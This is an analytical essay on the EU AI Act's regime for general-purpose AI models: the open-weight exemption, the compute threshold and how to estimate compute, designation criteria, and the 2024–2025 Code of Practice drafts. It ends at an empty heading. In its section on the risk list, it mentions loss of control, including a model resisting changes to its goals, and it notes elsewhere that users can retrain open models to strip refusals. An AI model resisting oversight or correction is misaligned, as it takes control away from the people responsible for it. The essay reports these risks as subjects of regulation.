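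These examples support openness about data and training, which the Act's exemption does not require, more than they support widening the exemption. The Pythia models were also far too small to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Scrutiny after release comes too late to withdraw a dangerous model. The signatories themselves wrote that openness alone was not enough and that AI needed standards and oversight.

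The argument from research is better. If the most capable models all stay closed, only their developers and the people they invite can study them in depth, and findings from small models may not apply to them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The Act's separate exemption for scientific research does not solve this, because it covers only models developed solely for research, not leading models released for general use. Developers could preserve some of the benefit by giving independent researchers access before release, but they would then choose who studies their models.

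Open models also help competition. A small company can adapt one for a fraction of the cost of training its own, without depending on a single supplier's prices. The joint paper cites an estimate that open-source software as a whole adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy. But the systemic-risk duties fall on the developer of the original model, which has already paid for an enormous training run, and rarely on the companies that adapt it. The duties harm competition only if the developer decides not to publish the model because of them.

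That would be a loss for Europe. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), recalls that American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron warned of the damage the United States could do if it could switch off access overnight. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it on its own machines, whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. The commentary describes European companies turning to Chinese open-weight models partly for this reason.

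The guidelines could make the problem worse. A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. A European company that builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway becomes the provider, and could have to answer for the safety of a model whose training it never saw. A licence that excluded Europeans would not be open-source, but companies that wanted the model would still face this problem.

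Having a model's weights protects European users from a foreign government, but it also makes it harder for the developer to stop criminals from misusing the model. Users can retrain the model to undo its refusals, as Hacker warned after the December deal, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* points out that they can often remove or bypass the watermarking that identifies its output. The developer can reliably address such dangers only before publication, and a full exemption would remove the legal duty to do so.

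The case for keeping the limit is strongest when a model has a dangerous capability that no public model yet has. It weakens once others have published equally capable weights, because holding back one more model then prevents little harm. A compute threshold does not distinguish between these cases, but the provider can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Hugging Face guide recommends doing this for very large models built mainly for research. Accepting well-supported arguments would protect useful open releases at less risk than exempting every open model.

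## How a model comes to be classed as a systemic risk

The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its stricter tier based on what the model can do. The law presumes that a model above the compute threshold is capable enough to qualify, but the provider can argue that this presumption is wrong for its model. The Commission can also add models below the threshold.

Article 3(65), quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

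Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* describes high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This standard depends on how a model compares with others, not on a fixed level of danger. A model can therefore drop out of the class because others overtake it, without becoming safer.

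The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as a possible justification that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. For example, a model becomes less dangerous to hospitals once they have repaired the weaknesses it could find in their networks. The justification is less convincing for dangers that are hard to defend against, such as help with making a biological weapon.

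### The presumption and the duty to notify

Under the text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. It also qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

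The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider is expected to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run begins. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training may push the model over it.

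If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider. The stricter duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, whether or not the Commission has acted.

### Contesting the presumption

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to the guidelines, it can do this by showing that the model does not match the most advanced models. If training is unfinished, the provider can forecast benchmark results, for example by extrapolating from how smaller versions improved with size. The Commission also asks for details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

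The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model was trained with 10^26. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must let the provider see and respond to a draft decision.

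A provider cannot avoid the systemic-risk tier by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could use its safety work to get out of the duty to continue that work.

Submitting arguments does not suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider receives the decision, but the Commission can reopen the case if the facts change or the information proves misleading. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the full procedure, which has no deadline for the Commission's answer. A small company with a model just over the threshold therefore has to comply fully however long the answer takes.

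### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces:

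- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training dataset;
- training compute, or related signs such as the cost, length or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, scalability and access to tools;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
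- the number of registered end users.

The Annex does not weight the criteria, so a provider cannot calculate in advance whether its model qualifies. The lack of weights also makes designation flexible enough for unusual cases. For example, a 2026 paper on the biological model ESM3 argued that it should be treated as a model with systemic risk, although its developers had trained it with only about a tenth of the threshold compute.

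Reach is the hardest criterion to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk, because the Act defines that risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, which a widely used model may not have. To designate a model without those capabilities, the Commission would have to argue that the model's impact was equivalent to that of the most advanced models, and the provider could contest this in court. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach and discusses risks, such as bias, that become serious when many people use a model.

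A designated provider has to comply from the moment it learns of the decision. After six months it can ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### The duties in the upper tier

Article 55 adds four duties to those of ordinary providers, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) summarises. The provider must:

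- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act leaves the details of the duties to the Code of Practice. The duties apply throughout the model's life, which the European Commission counts from the start of the main training run. For an open-weight developer, part of the cybersecurity duty matters mainly before release, because afterwards anyone can download the weights for free.

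### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token can be written as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated passes over the same data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

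Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those perform arithmetic. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

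C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No | No |

Both models are now well behind the leading ones, but they show how the choice of threshold affected which models were covered in 2024. If the threshold had been 10^26 FLOP, as in the Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023, the law would not have presumed systemic risk for either.

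The Commission's guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they offer the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is not dense, so using all 671 billion of its parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place it above Llama.

A provider can instead calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each one runs, its peak speed and the average share of that speed it achieves. In one example from the guidelines, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours to train, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This method also works for mixture-of-experts models, and the provider usually has the records because it pays for the chips.

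Either estimate may be off by up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly more than the threshold.

### Which operations count

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exclusions:

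| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the developer uses for distillation |
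| | Research that contributes only through lessons people learn from it |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

A provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one main training run as the same model, so later rounds of training add to the total. Using less precise arithmetic makes training faster but does not lower the total, because every operation counts equally.

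A developer that starts from another company's weights has to count the compute used to train them. A company that built a model on DeepSeek-V3 would start at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and reach the threshold after adding 6.7 × 10^24.

The rule on discarded data can add a lot to the compute a developer must count. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because it needs no backward pass. A developer that used Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens of private training data would have to count about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If it kept only the best tenth of the output, producing a trillion usable tokens would take about 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the way to the 10^25 threshold before training began.

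### When a model counts as general-purpose

The European Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after concluding that several small models it had used as examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

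The Commission meant the new threshold to correspond to a model with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, but its own examples show that the correspondence is loose. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

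The figure of 10^23 FLOP is only an indicator. A model that can just transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on the same extra data takes more compute in a larger model. With a fixed limit, a company could change a small model far more than a large one before becoming a provider.

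If a company modifying a model does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, the limit for the modification is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model with systemic risk becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk, and must notify the Commission and fulfil the duties in Article 55.

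Few companies will use a third of a model's original training compute to modify it. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be this large today and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

The rule measures the compute used to modify a model, so it can miss dangerous changes that need very little. Retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests takes a tiny fraction of the threshold, which is a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission could still act in principle, because its underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But someone who removes safeguards in order to misuse a model is unlikely to notify anyone.

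The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that providers can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications, which is a lot to expect of developers who publish their weights.

### The case for a compute threshold

A provider knows its planned training compute before a model exists, but no one can test the model's capabilities until it is at least partly trained. Compute is also easy to measure. Benchmark scores can vary with the wording of the questions, the tools available to the model and the time allowed, so a regulator would have to fix all these conditions before using a score as a legal threshold.

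The compute threshold is useful only if training compute is related to capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, argues that training compute is an indicator of a model's capabilities and risks. The research group Epoch AI also calls it a useful proxy, citing the link between compute and benchmark performance. Google pointed out in 2023 that the relationship is strongest when developers use similar methods.

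The threshold also leaves out most small developers, because few of them can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. For other developers, it is a first filter that only has to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Setting it somewhat too low is a smaller mistake than setting it somewhat too high, because the provider of a harmless model can contest the classification, whereas nobody has to assess the systemic risks of a dangerous model that falls below the threshold until the Commission designates it.

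This argument would be stronger if crossing the threshold led only to a closer look, but under the Act it also triggers the full duties at once. Compute is a good test for deciding who should report to the regulator, but a much weaker one for deciding who should comply with Article 55.

### Efficiency, distillation and reasoning

DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute and did better on most standard benchmarks. The compute threshold covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 was the more capable model by that measure.

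People disagree about whether such gains in efficiency mean the threshold should fall or rise. It should fall if the purpose is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, because developers need less compute each year to reach that level. It should rise if the purpose is to catch only the few leading models, because their developers keep using more compute. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second purpose. Recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, says the threshold should change with "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but not in which direction.

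The Commission's power to designate an efficient model is only a partial defense of the threshold, because the Commission first has to learn what the model can do. For an open-weight model, this may happen only after thousands of people have downloaded it.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a similar gap. The developer has to count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. In the example of a trillion tokens generated by Llama 3.1 405B, the developer would count compute equal to about 2% of what Meta used to train Llama. The smaller model could acquire much of the larger one's ability and remain far below the threshold.

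Counting the parent model's training compute as well would be worse. A model with 3 billion parameters distilled from Llama would start at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the law would presume systemic risk even if the model could do little more than summarise emails. A company that bought outputs from a competitor often could not find out how much compute the competitor had used in training. It is better to leave out the parent's compute and test distilled models that are nearly as capable as the most advanced ones.

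Reasoning models, which work through a question step by step before answering, raise a different problem because they can often solve harder questions when they have more time. The legal publisher LexisNexis reported growing doubts that compute in pre-training, the main training run, was still the most reliable proxy for capability.

The Commission's method partly answers this objection, because training a model to reason counts towards the total. But developers have achieved large improvements with comparatively little extra training. DeepSeek turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, and the training compute for both was still well below 10^25 FLOP combined. The computation a model performs while answering users does not count, since Recital 111 covers only what developers do before deployment. Including it would be impractical, because a provider cannot know in advance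 how long users will let a model work.

All three problems show that compute is a poor final test, but it doesn't follow that benchmarks could replace it. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another external study for the Joint Research Centre, describes the available safety benchmarks as still in development and proposes combining them with capability tests. The best arrangement would probably use compute to decide who must notify the Commission, and capability tests to decide which models stay in the tier. The Commission could move towards this without a new law, because Article 51 already lets it add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts.

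### How many models exceed the threshold

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outside estimates are rough because developers often do not disclose their training compute. Epoch AI reviews releases from companies with enough hardware for very large training runs. To find models from lesser-known developers, it looks for test scores at least as high as those of models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

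LexisNexis cites Epoch AI's estimates that the models above the threshold include OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2. Mistral, the company that had lobbied hardest against rules for models, released Large 2 in July 2024, less than eight months after the December deal. The law would presume that Large 2 poses systemic risk.

The number has grown quickly. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. The experts who wrote the safety chapter of the Code of Practice had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Both figures can be right because one provider can have several models, but they leave little room for growth.

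Much of the increase comes from better hardware. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 of these chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than two and a half days.

*Training Compute Thresholds* estimated in 2024 that the compute used for training was growing about fourfold a year. If that rate has continued, the threshold would have had to rise 64-fold between December 2023 and December 2026, from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, to keep pace with the leading models.

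### Attempts to revise the threshold

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can make the change through a delegated act, without a new legislative process.

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre published *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study by Erben, Negele and colleagues. According to its catalogue summary, Erben and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold and continuous assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also wanted clearer rules on how certain a provider must be that it will exceed the threshold before it has to notify, and discussed how to detect undeclared training runs. The study does not state the Commission's position.

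In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had opposed weakening the rules in 2023, also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the governments in September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

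If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the provider of an open-source model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would normally no longer have to assess systemic risks. It would also regain the exemption from preparing technical documentation and appointing a representative, as long as its licence qualified. Providers of models like Llama 3.1 405B would no longer have to test them, while DeepSeek-V3 and other efficient models would remain outside the presumption of systemic risk.

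A higher threshold makes sense if the tier is meant for the most advanced models, as the Act's definition says. But the Commission would then rely more on its power to designate models below the threshold, and it has not prioritized making that power easier to use. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 kept the threshold at 10^25.

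## Drafting the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The December 2023 deal set general duties for providers and left it to codes of practice to describe how to fulfil them. Article 56 of the AI Act made the AI Office responsible for getting a code written by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties took effect. The Office appointed independent experts to lead the work, and the final Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late.

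### What Article 56 asks for

The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Releases First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice at EU level. A code must cover the duties of all providers under Article 53 and the additional duties for models with systemic risk under Article 55. For those models, it should identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out how to assess and manage these risks in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, then judge whether the code is adequate.

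If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have imposed common rules through an implementing act. Companies could refuse to sign the code but could not opt out of those rules, so even companies that disliked the drafts had a reason to keep negotiating.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties and must demonstrate that their own measures fulfil them, as the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin points out. A large company can afford to design and defend its own measures, but a small one may find it cheaper to sign.

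Signing the Code does not guarantee that the Commission will find a provider compliant. The Spanish presidency's draft of November 2023 would have presumed compliance for providers that followed an approved code, but the final Act reserves that presumption for those that follow harmonised standards. The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) accordingly says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and that the Code could serve as a bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

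### Who wrote the Code

In 2023 the Parliament and the Spanish presidency disagreed over how much providers should be involved in drafting the codes. The AI Office later gave the job to independent chairs and vice-chairs. It chose them for their expertise and lack of financial interests, and also considered gender and geographic balance.

The chairs led four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert chaired the group on transparency and copyright, which concerned all providers. The other three groups dealt only with systemic-risk models. Matthias Samwald chaired the one on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on governance. Bengio had spoken out against weakening the rules in 2023, so companies that wanted a less demanding code could not expect him to agree easily.

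Nearly 1,000 stakeholders joined the process, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. An opening consultation received 427 submissions. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, less than four weeks over Christmas for the second, and 19 days for the third. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second.

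The survey on the first draft, the EU AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), gave participants little space to discuss risks. They could write up to 2,000 characters on each copyright measure, but only 500 on which risks to add to the list of systemic risks. They had another 500 to explain how the list should treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. For the last round, the chairs planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The providers therefore had this extra channel before their critics did. This is partly defensible because only the providers could say whether a measure was workable, but they also had the strongest interest in saying it was not.

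### Which risks every provider must assess

The chairs put some risks on a main list that every signatory with a model in the systemic-risk tier would have to assess. A signatory would assess other risks only if it judged them relevant. The table shows the main disputed items across the drafts.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale cyberattacks | Main list | Main list | Main list |
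| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Loss of control | Main list | Main list, as "loss of human oversight" | Main list, under its old name |
| Automated AI research | Main list | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list, with a narrower description |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list, if illegal | Optional |
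| Privacy and other fundamental rights | Not on the main list | For consideration | Optional |

Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer oversee or stop an autonomous model, remained a mandatory risk category throughout the drafting. The chairs restored the original name because participants found it clearer, and expanded the description to include resistance to changes in a model's goals.

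The discrimination entry had covered, for example, biased models that companies build into decisions about large numbers of people. The third draft reduced it to one example in an appendix. The appendix's heading also became weaker, changing from "Additional risks for consideration" in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) to "Other types of risks for potential consideration" in the third draft. A signatory would have to assess one of these risks only if the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities and the signatory could reasonably foresee that its model posed it.

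The third draft kept manipulation on the mandatory list of risks but described it differently. The second draft had referred to fundamental rights, democratic values and large-scale election interference. The third focused on distorting individuals' decisions, especially through long conversations, in ways likely to cause significant large-scale harm. It moved risks to democratic processes to the optional list.

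The chairs said they had limited the main list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the other risks serious but better addressed by the Act's rules for AI systems, data protection law and the EU's laws on online platforms. According to Gilbert + Tobin, another reason was that developers do not directly know how other companies use their models, and that those companies should be responsible for applications that violate rights.

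The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, criticized the first of these reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). Bias, for example, does not result from a model being more capable than others, since weaker models are biased too. CDT objected that a provider could ignore such a risk even in a model that millions of people used.

The Act's definition of systemic risk supports the chairs on this point, so CDT is partly objecting to the Act itself. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights, and some of that harm depends on advanced capabilities. A government searching millions of private messages for dissent, for example, would get much more from a leading model than from a weak one. The chairs had good reason to remove ordinary bias from the main list, but less reason to make the whole category of fundamental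 rights optional.

In a joint letter with other civil society groups, CDT (2025) warned that outside assessors would examine only the risks the provider had selected, so if a provider overlooked a danger to privacy, the assessors would not examine it either. This is a strong objection, because the third draft did tie outside assessment to the provider's selection. The groups also feared that if the Code became the model for a later technical standard, fundamental rights would remain optional in that standard.

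They were less convincing when they warned that providers could refuse to tell downstream companies about risks the providers had not selected. The duty to inform those companies comes from Article 53 and does not depend on systemic risk. The third draft also committed providers to supplying the information downstream companies needed to understand a model's limits and meet their own obligations.

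In March 2025, several members of the Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to the Commission, arguing that a code of practice could not narrow a law that the Parliament and the governments had agreed. In a note in the second draft in December 2024, the AI Office had pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the code, and suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in official guidelines instead.

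The final Code kept the third draft's four compulsory risks, but it also requires signatories to list other risks their model could pose and consider whether they are systemic. Gilbert + Tobin call this an attempt at compromise. Rights groups gained the requirement to look for other risks, but providers still decide whether those risks are systemic.

### How far outside evaluation is compulsory

In November 2023, the Spanish presidency dropped its demand for outside testing, and the Act leaves open who tests a model. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

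The chairs revived the demand for independent testing in their first draft. Signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* immediately noted that the Act itself did not provide for this.

Model providers made three objections. There were too few qualified assessors, outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and a requirement to be tested before release could turn into a system of official approval. Other participants insisted on compulsory testing. In the second draft, the chairs tried to satisfy both by limiting outside assessment to two situations:

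- the provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market;
- the provider lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself, for example because the assessment required classified information.

A provider that looked for an assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also release the model against an assessor's advice, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. The report was due only when the provider released the model, so the Office would have no chance to approve or reject the model beforehand. These provisions largely addressed the fear of an approval system.

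The chairs made outside assessment the default in the third draft. It would cover "all systemic risks identified", unless the model was derived from one that had already passed the Code's process, or was at least as safe as another model on the market. Providers had until 2 November 2025 to find assessors and could reject any who would not protect trade secrets. If they found none, they had to count the missing assessment as an additional source of risk when deciding whether to release the model.

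Exempting models that are no more dangerous than existing ones makes sense, because the greatest uncertainty is about new capabilities. But the provider would make the comparison itself, and would need enough information about the other model's safeguards, design and capabilities. The chairs assumed that a provider had this information only for its own models and for fully open-source ones. OpenAI could therefore compare a new model with several of its earlier ones. A newcomer usually could not use OpenAI's models for comparison, so it would have to pay for outside assessors unless a suitable open model existed.

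In their notes on models derived from safe ones, the chairs warned that a broad definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole" in the exemption, and they asked participants for criticism.

Companies were right that legislators had considered compulsory outside testing in 2023 and left it out of the law. The chairs could answer that the words "as appropriate" imply that outside testing is sometimes appropriate, and that their job was to say when. Both arguments are reasonable, but the dispute matters less because signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that objects to outside assessors can decline to sign and try to persuade the Commission that its internal testing is good enough. The final Code requires signatories to obtain outside evaluation before release except in narrow circumstances.

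### Open-source and small providers

The transparency chapter kept the Act's exemption for open-source models, but the copyright chapter applied to every provider, and one of its measures conflicted with open-source licensing. Under the second draft, signatories would have had to forbid users to infringe copyright with the model, a restriction that traditional open-source licences do not allow. In the third draft, the chairs exempted models under free and open-source licences from this measure. In the final Code, Gilbert + Tobin report, developers of these models must "alert users to the prohibition" in the documentation, without changing the licence. The notice places almost no burden on developers, but it probably protects authors very little, since someone determined to infringe copyright will ignore it.

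The chairs acknowledged in every round that developers who release the weights of models with systemic risk have fewer ways to control what happens to those models afterward, and they made some specific allowances. The third draft dropped the requirement to monitor models after their withdrawal, which was especially hard for open-weight developers, and it required protection against theft only for unreleased weights.

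The third draft, however, became stricter on access for researchers. The second draft had accepted releasing a model "under a free and open-source licence" as one way to let outsiders study it after release. The third accepted only "fully open-sourcing" it, which meant publishing the training data and full code as well as the weights. The Act's open-source exemption does not require this much. A developer that published only the weights would have to run a research programme and provide online access to a model that anyone could already download. Free access would still help researchers who could not afford the hardware to run a very large model, but the measure seems designed for closed models.

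Small companies received fewer firm promises as drafting went on. The wording on simplified ways of complying changed from "will be provided" where appropriate in the second draft to "should be possible" in the third. The second draft had also exempted small and medium-sized companies from handling copyright complaints, but under the third, every signatory was expected to accept them. In return, a small company that could not meet the scientific standards for testing could agree on an alternative with the AI Office, and it could put one person in charge of overseeing risk instead of a committee.

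For this purpose, the chairs defined a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either less than €50 million in turnover or less than €43 million in assets. Such a company could conceivably reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 5.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at the speed the Commission assumes. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay. The allowances in the safety chapter could therefore matter, although far more small companies would deal only with copyright and documentation.

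EU law requires internal whistleblowing channels only in companies with at least 50 workers, and the second draft merely encouraged smaller signatories to protect staff who reported problems. After complaints about this gap, the chairs' third draft committed all signatories with models in the systemic-risk tier, regardless of size, not to retaliate against workers who informed the AI Office about systemic risks.

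### Pressure on the final text

The chairs reduced paperwork in the third draft in response to companies' complaints. The second draft had contained numerical indicators, such as the percentage of commitments for which a provider had written procedures, with a target of 100%. Some participants took these indicators for compulsory targets. The chairs removed them all, partly because a provider could meet them without making its model any safer. They also replaced six-monthly reviews with yearly ones, unless something important changed sooner, and cut the commitments for models with systemic risk from 19 to 16.

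The chairs accepted that the drafts had in some cases gone beyond the Act. The second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and reports, with sensitive passages removed. The third required them to publish only what was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks. The chairs also dropped a measure on recording how many people and businesses used a model, because the Act did not require it. This meant the AI Office lost a convenient source of information for designating models.

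Other changes made the Code stricter. Signatories would have to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, and the third draft set deadlines for reporting them, as short as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The chairs therefore did not give way to industry on every point between the second and third drafts, although rights groups lost on the issue that mattered most to them.

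The American government joined the companies' campaign in April 2025, when its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. Shortly before publication, 46 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year delay. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapping, and that European "champions" were under threat. France and Germany had made the latter argument for Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023.

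A Commission spokesperson rejected the request: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." But the Code was late, so providers had only 23 days between its publication and the date their duties began.

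## What the Code requires on catastrophic risks

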